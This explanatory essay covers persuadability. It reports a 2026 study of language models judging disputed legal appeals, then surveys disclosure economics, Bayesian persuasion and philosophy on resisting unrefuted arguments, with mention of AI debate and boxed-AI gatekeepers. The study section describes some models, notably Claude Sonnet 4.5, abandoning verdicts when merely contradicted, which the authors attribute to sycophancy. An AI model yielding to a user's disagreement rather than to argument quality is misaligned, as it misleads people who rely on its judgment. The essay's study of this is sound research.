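Studies of students cover a narrow range of ability. Language models vary much more, and researchers can give each of them the same argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested models as judges of 15 real legal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The cases were appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, so competent experts could reasonably have decided them either way.

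In the simplest test, a model first decided a case from the facts and the central legal question. It then received an argument, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. The researchers presented this argument both in a fresh prompt that omitted the model's earlier decision and as a reply to that decision in the same conversation.

The table gives the share of trials in which models changed their verdict. Each range covers two versions or settings of a model, which differ in how much the model reasons before answering.

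| Model | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77–82% | 63–85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70–82% | 53–77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72–81% | 78–84% |
| Mistral and Magistral Small | 75–86% | 90–92% |

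Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's large models (the first three rows) were much harder to persuade than the same companies' small ones. Earlier studies that Suttle and Lillis review also found that larger models, and models that reason at length, were harder to persuade, and that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. So far, these findings are what we would expect from the common argument.

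Size alone doesn't protect a model, though. Suttle and Lillis class DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B as large, yet a single argument in a fresh prompt overturned their verdicts in 74% to 93% of trials. Qwen3-32B resisted no better than a version a quarter of its size when the argument came in a fresh prompt, but somewhat better when it came as a reply. The models that did resist all came from three companies that publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell whether better legal reasoning or some other part of the training made them more resistant.

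The cases had no agreed answer, so changing a verdict was not necessarily a mistake. A judge who hears a good new point should sometimes reconsider. But GPT-5.1 always argued against whichever side the model had picked. If a model changes its verdict 90% of the time under those conditions, whoever argues with it is deciding the case.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the oddest results in the table. It rarely changed its verdict when it read the argument in a fresh prompt, but changed it more than half the time when the same argument came as a reply. GPT-5.1, by contrast, apparently became more stubborn after committing to a verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference between Claude's two results to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that developers can instil by training models to be helpful. If they are right, much of the effect came from the disagreement itself, and a worse argument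 might have worked nearly as well. The earlier experiments that challenged models with bare assertions fit this explanation, since models that were about equally accurate differed enormously in how often they backed down.

### Looking resistant by being confused

Courts hear both sides, so Suttle and Lillis also gave each judge two opposing arguments at once. Four models of differing skill wrote the arguments: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each argued for a randomly assigned party, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as the distance from that half. If one advocate beats another in 75% of trials, the judge scores 0.25 for that pair.

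Every judge favoured the stronger advocate, which won on average between about 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-5.1 faced GPT-4o, the most unevenly matched pair, one version of DeepSeek 3.1 sided with GPT-5.1 in about 90% of trials.

The least persuadable judge on this measure was GPT-5 nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to a minimum. But it changed its verdict 82% of the time in the one-sided test with a fresh prompt. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments, it reversed its decision in 58% of trials, more than the 50% expected by chance. It seems to have been hard to sway only because it could not tell which argument was better. This is the low end of McGuire's scale, where a message has little influence because the listener takes in so little of it.

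Order affected the stronger models less. Swapping the order of the parties changed the verdict in 11% to 18% of trials for the large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 22% to 58% for the small ones. This resembles the result with the students in Toronto, except that the weaker models did not all prefer the party that spoke last. Mistral Small chose the second party 65% of the time, and one version of Qwen3-8B tended to choose the first.

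Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency. Magistral Small, for example, gave its usual verdict only 71% of the time even when it saw no arguments. Two runs of such a model could disagree in up to 41% of trials (2 × 0.71 × 0.29), so its 38% reversal rate may have nothing to do with order. The same calculation for GPT-5 nano gives 40%, well below its observed reversal rate of 58%.

Judges can be right to favour the better advocate if that advocate has made better points. To test whether the substance of the arguments affected the judges' decisions, Suttle and Lillis had two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against a copy of itself. One copy had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other had not. Across four judges, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons. If the summary made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would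 happen by chance only once in 256 times. The margins were small, however. The judges apparently responded to legal substance, but this test does not show how much of GPT-5.1's advantage over GPT-4o came from substance rather than style.

### Whether persuading and resisting are one skill

The common argument and its mirror image both depend on intelligence being a single quantity that makes an agent better at persuading and at resisting. If it is, two agents who are equally good at one should be about equally good at the other. The legal experiments allow a rough comparison of the two abilities, because three of the advocates also served as judges.

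GPT-5.1 fits the idea, since it was the most persuasive advocate and one of the hardest judges to persuade. But in the one-sided test it was reading arguments it had written itself, and it may have already considered and rejected the same points when it decided the case.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fit this pattern less well. They were about equally persuasive as advocates, but as listeners in a conversation, Claude abandoned its verdict in 55% to 66% of trials and Gemini, by then version 3.1, in 10% or 11%. Evidently, an agent can match another at constructing arguments and still be far worse at resisting them. When each model read the argument in a fresh prompt, the gap between them was only a few percentage points, so the difference probably has more to do with how their developers trained them to treat a user who disagrees than with how well they reason about law.

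## What a listener gains by allowing for the persuader's motives

A car buyer who knows nothing about engines still knows that the dealer wants to sell the car. If the dealer talks at length about the paintwork and never mentions the service history, the buyer can guess that the history is bad. The buyer has then resisted the dealer without finding a flaw in anything the dealer said, which should be impossible according to premise 2 of the common argument.

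Economists have studied how far listeners can protect themselves by allowing for the persuader's motives. In their models the persuader usually picks the best message that the rules allow, so a listener who is safe in such a model would also be safe from a more intelligent persuader.

### Assuming the worst about what a seller leaves out

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. He can withhold facts or describe them vaguely, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. His commission rises with his sales, so he always wants the buyer to think well of the product.

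Suppose goods have a quality from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and every seller can prove the quality of his goods. A buyer who hears nothing from a seller might assume average quality, which is 3. But then sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to prove their quality, and only sellers of 1s, 2s and 3s would stay silent. The average among those is 2, so sellers of 3s would speak up too. That leaves 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so sellers of 2s would also speak up. In the end only sellers of 1s have nothing to gain by speaking, and the buyer can take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

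Vague claims don't help the seller either. If he says the quality is "at least 3", the buyer concludes that it is exactly 3, because a seller whose product rated a 4 would have said "at least 4".

Milgrom proved that a buyer who understands how sellers behave learns the truth about every product. A seller can always reveal everything, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with too low an estimate. The buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either.

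The buyer's attitude, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", requires no knowledge of how the product works and no skill at refuting arguments. In the raffle described earlier, a listener who assumed the worst about the two facts the persuader left out would have rejected the false claim. But the listener would have had to know that the persuader had two more facts. Milgrom's result depends on the same kind of knowledge, because he assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back.

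Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use an older idea to relax this assumption, which is that some persuaders really have nothing to report. Suppose that only half of the sellers have had their goods tested, and that nobody can prove that they have *not* had a test. Among 100 sellers, 50 are silent because they have no results, and their goods have an average quality of 3. If the sellers who know they have 1s and 2s also stay silent, they add 20 more with an average of 1.5. The average quality behind silence is then

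(50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5) / 70 ≈ 2.6.

Sellers of 3s still prefer to prove their quality, but sellers of 1s and 2s do better by staying silent and passing as untested, so the unravelling stops there. The buyer is right on average about silent sellers but overvalues 20 bad products. A buyer who still assumed the worst would not overvalue anything, but would treat every untested product as a 1 and miss many good purchases.

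Outside markets, silence has even more possible causes. In a 2019 post on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that people who stop defending a view give others some reason to think they have run out of arguments. Readers replied that people also go quiet because defending an unpopular view can harm them, or because they have given up on the listener.

### Two persuaders with opposed interests

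Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between persuaders can protect a listener who takes whatever they hear at face value, if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose a seller whose product has a quality of 3 out of 5 says that the quality is at least 3. A naive buyer averages 3, 4 and 5 and expects a quality of 4. Now suppose there is also a rival who loses business whenever the buyer overrates this product, and who can prove the same facts as the seller. The rival will show that the quality is no higher than 3. If the buyer's estimate were too low, the seller would correct it instead. The only estimate that neither of them wants to correct is the true one, so the buyer can reach it just by following their proofs, without drawing conclusions from silence or knowing which party wants what.

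Competition between persuaders stops working if they all want to hide the same fact. Suppose two car dealers sell only diesels, and both know that the city is about to ban diesel cars. Each wants to win the customer from the other, but both want the customer to buy a diesel, so neither will mention the ban. Ten more diesel dealers would not help. Competition also fails if the rival doesn't know the damaging fact or cannot prove it. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition is not generally enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated listener who knows the relevant variables and what the persuaders want may not need competition, because scepticism can bring out the truth even with a single persuader.

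Even a sophisticated listener can be worse off with a second persuader if evidence is expensive to present. Suppose that a firm in a lawsuit has mildly helpful documents, which it would have to pay lawyers to prepare. If it presents nothing, the court will think its case is worse than it is, so the firm may decide to pay. Now suppose an opponent will also address the court. The firm thinks its case is better than the court will assume, so it expects the opponent's behaviour to move the court, on average, towards the firm's own view. For example, the court will notice if the opponent has nothing damaging to present. Staying silent therefore hurts the firm less than before, and it is more likely to save its money. Kartik and colleagues show that the court can lose more evidence from the firm than it gains from the opponent.

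The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than speaking, costs money. In January 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. When persuaders face penalties like this, adding another persuader makes each one reveal more, and the listener always benefits. If neither speaking nor hiding costs anything, a second persuader adds their own evidence but does not change what the first one reveals.

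These results matter for proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, which a later section examines. The debaters' opposed interests help the judge only if the debaters can prove the relevant facts and at least one would gain by doing so.

### Steering a rational judge

A listener may also face a persuader who hides nothing but chooses what evidence to produce. The best-known example is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants correct verdicts and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both put that probability at 30%.

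The prosecutor chooses the investigation and has to report the result honestly. If he ordered no tests, the judge would acquit everyone. If he ordered a perfect test, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. He can get more convictions with a less informative test. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three out of seven innocent people share the culprit's blood group. The prosecutor orders only a blood-group test. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

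| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| No match | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. Knowing why the prosecutor chose this test does not help her. A match does mean that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she has no false premise or faulty step to find, yet the prosecutor has led her to the wrong verdict on 30 innocent people.

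The investigation also doesn't improve her accuracy, so only the prosecutor benefits from it. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the blood test, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70.

But there is a limit to what he can achieve. The judge's beliefs after the investigation have to average out to her prior:

0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 50% = 30%.

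A listener who updates correctly cannot expect the evidence to leave her more convinced on average, because then she should already be more convinced before she sees it. So the prosecutor cannot make her more confident of guilt in some cases without making her less confident in others. He benefits only because she would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so lowering her belief to 0% loses him no convictions.

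The averaging rule also gives a ceiling on the number of convictions. Every convicted defendant must have a probability of guilt at or above the judge's threshold, and the other probabilities cannot be negative, so

share convicted ≤ prior / threshold.

With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the ceiling is 60%, which the blood test reaches. No prosecutor could do better, however intelligent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with the same rational listener gives the persuader a larger gain than their model does, so a persuader who can lie or hide results cannot exceed 60% either.

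The judge could defend herself by committing in advance to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor could then get at most 33 convictions, and only by ordering a much better test that still matched all 30 guilty defendants but only about 3 of the innocent ones. The judge would be right in about 97 cases out of 100 instead of 70. A judge who decides each case on its merits can't hold to this rule, because once she has seen a result that puts the probability of guilt at 50%, she has no reason to ignore it. The rule helps only if a better test is available. If blood groups were the only evidence anyone could obtain, a judge bound by the rule would acquit all the guilty defendants as well.

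The prosecutor also has to know the judge well. Suppose he designs the test for a prior of 30%, but the judge's prior is 25%. A match then raises her belief to only about 44%, and she convicts nobody. A perfect test would have given him 25 convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a version of this problem in which an inexperienced prosecutor faces an experienced judge and does not know the prior probability of guilt.

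A listener's belief after seeing evidence can be expected to equal her prior only if the average is calculated using that prior, so someone with a different prior may expect the evidence to change her mind. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), two people start with different priors, and roughly speaking, each expects better evidence to bring the other's view closer to their own on average. If 60% of defendants are guilty but the judge starts at 30%, about 77% of defendants would match, and her belief would rise to an average of about 39%, closer to the true rate.

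Real listeners are hard to compare with the ideal one. In the experiments described earlier, AI persuaders moved people towards the assigned position on all ten topics. A listener who knew that the persuader would argue for that side regardless, and already had a fair idea of what the evidence was like, should not have expected to move that way every time. But agreement with a policy is not a probability, and some listeners may have learned facts they had good reason to find surprising.

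### Interpretations supplied after the fact

Sceptical buyers and judges still have to know what the evidence means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) dropped that requirement in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, everyone sees the same data and the persuader offers an interpretation. The listener compares it with any other interpretation they have and adopts the one that makes the data most probable.

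For example, an investor might want to know how likely an entrepreneur's sixth start-up is to succeed after the first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the rate has stayed the same throughout, the general form of Laplace's rule, (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), gives 4/7, or 57%.

The entrepreneur tells the investor that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. The rule then gives 4/5, or 80%. His story also fits the record better. If his success rate never changed, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. If it changed after the second start-up, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 1/12 (8.3%). The record is five times as probable under the false story as under the true one,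 so the investor adopts the false one.

Her mistake was to ignore that the entrepreneur chose the date of the change after seeing the results. A rule about omissions would not have helped her, since he left nothing out. Suppose she had instead assumed in advance a 10% chance that a change had happened somewhere in the record, with each of the four possible dates equally likely. Averaging over all five interpretations would have given her an estimate of about 61%, much closer to 57% than to 80%. This habit is demanding, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that experimental economists began publicly registering their hypotheses in advance only fairly recently. When they let listeners average over interpretations, or demand a better fit from persuaders with an obvious bias, their main results stay qualitatively the same.

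There is a limit here too. Suppose an investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good, and will invest in one if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. She believes that a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year and a bad one 25%. One fund had high returns last year. By her own interpretation, the chance of this was 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%. The high returns raise her belief that the fund is good to 43%, so she would not invest.

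Her broker would like to tell her that only good funds ever have high returns. But in that case the chance of high returns would have been only 20%, so her own interpretation fits better and she keeps it. To win, the broker's story has to make high returns at least 35% likely, which means admitting that some bad funds have them too. The most he can achieve is 20/35, or 57%. That is enough to get her to invest, but he cannot make her certain. In general,

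highest possible belief = prior / probability of the data under the listener's own interpretation,

or certainty if that comes to more than 100%. So a listener who can already explain the data well is hard to mislead. More data may make things worse, because a long and fairly random record is improbable under any simple interpretation, including the true one. The investor in the start-up had given the record a probability of only 1.7%, which left the entrepreneur plenty of room.

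Intelligence probably helps a listener more against a persuader's interpretations than against a seller's omissions, because an able listener can think of other interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners cannot do this. They compare persuaders to comedians, who are better than their audiences at coming up with jokes, even though audiences can tell which jokes are funny. They also note that some listeners could not interpret the data at all on their own. A patient may understand test results better with a doctor's slanted interpretation than with none, though not as well as with the correct one.

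Competition works differently here. Suppose a rival tells the investor that the first two start-ups were bound to fail and the next three were bound to succeed, whatever the entrepreneur's ability. This story gives the record a probability of 100%, so no other story can fit it better. It protects her from the 80% story, but only because she can no longer learn anything from the record about the sixth start-up, and she returns to her original estimate of 50%. Because rivals can easily beat the true interpretation, even an honest adviser may do better by offering a false one that fits the record too well and leads to the right belief.

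*Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, in which persuaders offer stories about what causes what and can reveal further variables that prove part of a rival's story false. A listener who has seen such a proof never returns to that story. If someone eventually benefits from exposing each false link, the listener ends up with the truth. When stories compete only on how well they fit the data, and persuaders can keep adding new data, the listener might switch between them forever.

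### Unknown aims and limited computing power

A sceptical listener needs to know which way the persuader wants to push them. The car buyer can assume the worst about a missing service history only because the dealer wants to make the car look good. Suppose instead that an adviser knows the quality of some goods, again from 1 to 5, and is equally likely to want the buyer's estimate to be high or low, but the buyer doesn't know which. If the buyer takes silence to mean a 3, an adviser who wants a high estimate will prove the 4s and 5s and hide the 1s and 2s, and one who wants a low estimate will do the reverse. The goods the adviser stays silent about then do average 3, so neither side has a reason to change. In two cases out of five, the adviser hides a quality above or below 3.

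*Strategic Argumentation*, a paper on experts whose preferences the listener does not know, notes that much of the earlier literature assumes those preferences are known. It also asks why biased experts sometimes volunteer facts that count against their own case. They may do so to look impartial, in which case a listener cannot treat such candour as proof of good intentions. A gatekeeper deciding whether a boxed AI is safe has the same difficulty, because much of the task is finding out what the AI wants.

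The rational listeners in these models also have unlimited computing power. Like the listener in Wojtowicz's model, they can work through every possible case, which is rarely practical outside simple examples. The same objection came up in the discussion of *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI. The models also assume that producing a message takes no effort or resources, and Wojtowicz observes that relatively few economists have studied what producing a persuasive one requires.

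Milgrom considered a buyer with limited attention. If the buyer can take in only *k* of the facts, the seller reports the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst of those. A buyer who reads three glowing reviews on a dealer's website can similarly assume that the dealer had no better ones. But Milgrom's buyer still has to know how many facts there are and work out exactly what the missing ones imply, so the model limits only how much the buyer can read.

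It is hard to tell whether real listeners come close to such calculations, even when researchers can read their reasoning. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had language models play both persuader and listener. The listening models' written reasoning usually took the persuader's information into account, but the researchers had difficulty measuring whether the models had changed their beliefs by a rational amount.

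## Rejecting an argument one cannot refute

A car buyer can protect himself by asking what the dealer has left out, but that doesn't help a listener who has all the relevant facts, goes through an argument carefully and still finds nothing wrong with it. According to premise 2 of the common argument, a listener who can't find the flaw in a bad argument can't resist it. Anyone can refuse to change their mind, though it is less obvious that refusing can be reasonable.

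In the fifth century BC the Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, a walker must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, then half of what remains after that, and so on without end. Nobody can complete infinitely many stages, so nobody can cross a room. People went on crossing rooms, and they were right to reject the conclusion. But mathematicians had no rigorous theory of infinite sums, on which 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is exactly 1, until the nineteenth century. (Some philosophers doubt that even this fully answers Zeno.)

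The English philosopher G. E. Moore turned this kind of stubbornness into a method. Some principles drawn from David Hume implied that Moore could not know there was a pencil in front of him. Moore replied that he was more certain of the pencil than of the principles, so he rejected the principles.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose an argument has three premises, and its conclusion must be true if they all are. A listener who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.1% can't consistently give more than 0.1% to all three premises being true. The probabilities that each premise is false must then add up to at least 99.9%, so at least one premise must have a 33.3% or greater chance of being false, however plausible the premises sound. The listener can work this out without knowing which premise it is.

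This reasoning depends on that 0.1%, though. The paper *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes Moore's idea that common-sense beliefs are more plausible than the philosophical claims that conflict with them. Common sense has been wrong before, as when hardly anyone in 1500 doubted that the Earth stood still. Frege, too, could have told Russell that he was surer of his axioms than of any clever argument against them, and he would have been wrong. So a listener who wants to dismiss an argument needs to be confident in the opposite view and also to ask how often an unsound argument would survive the checks they have made.

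### How much a compelling argument shows

Suppose a listener gives a claim a prior probability of 10%, and a persuader argues for it whether or not it is true. A moderately able persuader makes a compelling case 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A compelling case is therefore 8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives 8 to 9, or a posterior probability of 47%.

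A very strong persuader makes a compelling case 99% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.1, and the posterior is 11%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true.

| Persuader | True claims that sound compelling | False claims that sound compelling | Chance that a compelling claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
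| Moderate | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Very strong | 99 | 810 | 11% |

A very strong persuader is better at defending both truths and falsehoods, but only the skill with falsehoods weakens a compelling argument as evidence. If a persuader could make a compelling case for 99% of truths but only 10% of falsehoods, hearing one would raise the listener's belief to 52%.

A listener who believed exactly the claims they couldn't refute would judge 890 of the moderate persuader's 1,000 claims correctly, but only 189 of the very strong persuader's. Rejecting every claim would give 900 correct verdicts in both cases. The very strong persuader's rare failures are more informative than the successes. If that persuader can't make a claim sound convincing, the probability that the claim is true falls from 10% to about 1%.

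### Learned helplessness about arguments

Listeners rarely know these percentages, but they can sometimes discover how easily they are fooled. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how he discovered this in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously correct too. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him in the same way, and this continued for several more rounds.

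He escaped by reading other unorthodox authors, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. They traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. So at least some of the arguments that had seemed practically proven to him were wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

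In psychology, "learned helplessness" means that an animal or person stops trying to escape something unpleasant because earlier attempts failed. Alexander applies the term to people who stop trying to evaluate certain arguments. If someone gives Alexander a good case that historians are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should keep their prior.

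Alexander rejects arguments he cannot refute only on notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He thinks people with little education should do this much more widely, since a smooth politician or businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. He thinks they protect themselves by refusing any belief that sounds weird. But what sounds weird varies between social circles, and in some it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

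Alexander also suspects that intelligence can stop people from learning this caution. A bright engineer who has never been badly misled by an argument may act on a good argument for something terrible. Alexander suggests this partly explains why many terrorists are well educated. This is speculation, but it fits the finding that intelligent people are better at defending their own side than at finding objections to it.

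*Epistemic learned helplessness*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, adds that the arguments people hear are not a random sample. Someone known to be persuadable attracts persuaders with bad motives. Unorthodox theories with weak arguments rarely win capable supporters, so the ones people hear about tend to sound good whether or not they are true. One reader said he would probably lose a debate to someone who thought the Earth was shrinking, because that person would have studied the evidence for plate tectonics in order to attack it, while he believed in plate tectonics without ever having looked up the evidence.

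### Amateurs and experts

Alexander refuses to change his mind because he doesn't trust his own judgment of the arguments. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people may also dismiss an argument because they know its conclusion is false. His *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) sets out the reasoning of his earlier book in three steps.

1. A person can know that something is true even after studying an argument against it and finding no flaw.
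2. Someone who knows a fact should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

So someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing John F. Kennedy should not be willing to lose confidence because of an argument that Oswald was following orders, even if every step of the argument seems right. Fantl intends this to apply to disputed questions such as global warming and the existence of God, as well as to trick arguments like Zeno's.

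Fantl defends the first step by pointing out that unsurprising evidence counts for little. An amateur should expect to miss flaws in technical arguments, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. The same failure is stronger evidence for an expert, who would expect to find a flaw if there were one. In the example above, the listener's lack of expertise could raise the share of false claims that sound compelling from 10% to 90%, just as the persuader's skill did. If he is right, a less able listener is sometimes more entitled to resist an argument than a more able one.

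Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limitations of the Open Mind* objects that amateurs who can't evaluate arguments about the climate have no better grounds for trusting the arguments behind their existing view. The reviewer thinks amateurs are actually relying on experts. A reader can dismiss a clever argument that some contradictions are true because they know that most logicians reject it, and without that knowledge they should waver. The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless argument against it. The expert may lose the knowledge, and it seems absurd that the novice should keep it.

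*Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) also questions whether being an amateur helps. In reply, Fantl accepts that amateurs may lose their knowledge if they learn that an expert could find no flaw in the argument. But Fantl holds that amateurs whose only reason for doubt is the argument itself can presume that an expert would find a flaw. This seems reasonable, though it concedes a good deal to Ballantyne, since the amateur's confidence now depends on what experts would say.

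Fantl also admits that his book offers little guidance on how to tell whether one knows something. He compares his principle to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, which is true even though a cook can be wrong about the ingredients. But a conspiracy theorist who feels certain will apply the principle as readily as a historian would.

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three options for an ordinary person in doubt about a public controversy: adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or assess the arguments themselves. He argues that the third, which teachers usually recommend, is rarely the best. Nobody would choose an instrument that is right 60% of the time over one that is right 80% of the time, even if the less accurate instrument is their own mind. He concludes that the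 person should believe the experts when they agree and suspend judgment when they don't, since an outsider is unlikely to settle the matter.

A listener could compromise by using both instruments. Suppose their errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. If both instruments give the same answer, it is right 86% of the time, and if they differ, the better instrument is right 73% of the time. The listener's own assessment should therefore change how confident they are, but never which answer they believe. Huemer adds that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, which could make the compromise worse than deferring.

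He makes exceptions for questions that experts haven't discussed, such as personal decisions, and for those where bias has kept the experts from thinking properly. The second exception matters here, because the most able agent in a conversation may be the persuader, and a listener who deferred to ability alone would believe whatever the persuader said. Deferring works only if the experts are trying to get the answer right. (The next section discusses how to tell which of two experts to trust.)

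### Evidence that one has decided to ignore

If knowing something is true entitles people to ignore arguments against it, they might never have to change their minds. Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. The reasoning is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

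The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a driver who knows that her car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague then says he saw a tow truck take away a car just like it. If knowing where her car is lets her dismiss any evidence against it, she can dismiss his report, then a call from the towing company, and then the empty parking space.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The driver knew where her car was until she heard Doug's report. Now she doesn't know, so she is no longer entitled to call the report misleading. Suppose she was 99% sure that the car was there, and that Doug would report a tow 90% of the time if there had been one and 0.1% of the time if there hadn't. After his report, there is a 90% chance that the car is gone.

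Kripke pointed out that a determined dogmatist could keep his knowledge by avoiding Doug and his counterevidence. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly objects that Fantl's view would entitle a viewer who knows that George Washington was the first American president to change the channel before historians could testify that he wasn't. Fantl accepts the dogmatist's conclusion in some cases, though he doesn't think knowledge survives every kind of counterevidence.

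The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an ideal reasoner can't expect to make worse decisions by looking at evidence that takes no time or effort to examine. But examining evidence does take time, and people can misread it. Someone who expects to find Velikovsky convincing whether or not he is right has little to gain from reading him.

The encyclopedia also describes an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives. His reason is what he has learned about its source, and it would hold even if he had no opinion about the accounts. This is a much better reason for ignoring an argument than already knowing the answer. The driver also couldn't use it to dismiss Doug, who would hardly ever report a tow that hadn't happened.

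### Misjudging the persuader

A listener who reasons like the auditor has to know how good the persuader is at defending falsehoods. If the listener is unsure, a surprisingly good case for an unlikely claim is mainly evidence of the persuader's skill. Suppose the listener in the earlier example thinks the persuader is equally likely to be moderate or very strong. A compelling case then raises the probability of the claim from 10% to about 17%, and the probability that the persuader is very strong from 50% to 84%.

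Listeners do worse when they either underestimate or overestimate a persuader's skill. A listener who mistakes a very strong persuader for a moderate one will end up at 47% instead of 11%, so a persuader can gain by seeming clumsy. If a listener instead mistakes an honest expert for a master of rhetoric, they will learn almost nothing from the expert, and a rival can encourage this mistake by warning everyone how clever the expert is.

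The chance that a false argument sounds compelling also depends on whether the listener can check it. Nobody, however clever, can produce false factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 that survive a careful multiplication. A listener who distrusted an able persuader's checkable arguments as much as the uncheckable ones would reject some true conclusions without being any better protected against false ones.

### Critics and questions

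In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that a listener who can't check an argument alone can look at whether its critics have failed. One person's inability to find a flaw is weak evidence for the argument, but the evidence is much stronger if many knowledgeable people wanted to find one and couldn't. Armstrong estimated that 30% of the strength of the argument that advanced AI is dangerous came from the argument itself and 70% from the failure of its critics.

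Suppose the very strong persuader has made a compelling case, and the listener now gives the claim an 11% chance of being true. Ten critics then look for a flaw in the argument. Each has a 30% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and none mistakes a sound argument for a flawed one. If all ten find nothing, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 81% if they worked independently, but only to about 15% if they think so much alike that they amount to one critic.

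The listener still has to decide whether the critics have failed. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that creationists think every criticism of creationism has failed, and that someone who controls a discussion can let in only weak objections. Armstrong granted that this was a judgment call. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky is also a warning, because he found each round of replies devastating. It would be better evidence if the critics admitted defeat, as Frege did. One reader noted that, conversely, if experts have properly considered an argument and remain unconvinced, that counts against it.

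A listener with no critics to consult can still ask questions. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion claimed that he could defeat false arguments from someone significantly smarter by asking accurate questions, as long as the other person couldn't fabricate evidence. He thought this depended mainly on recognising when one has not yet understood something, and on not accepting an argument just because one can't answer it.

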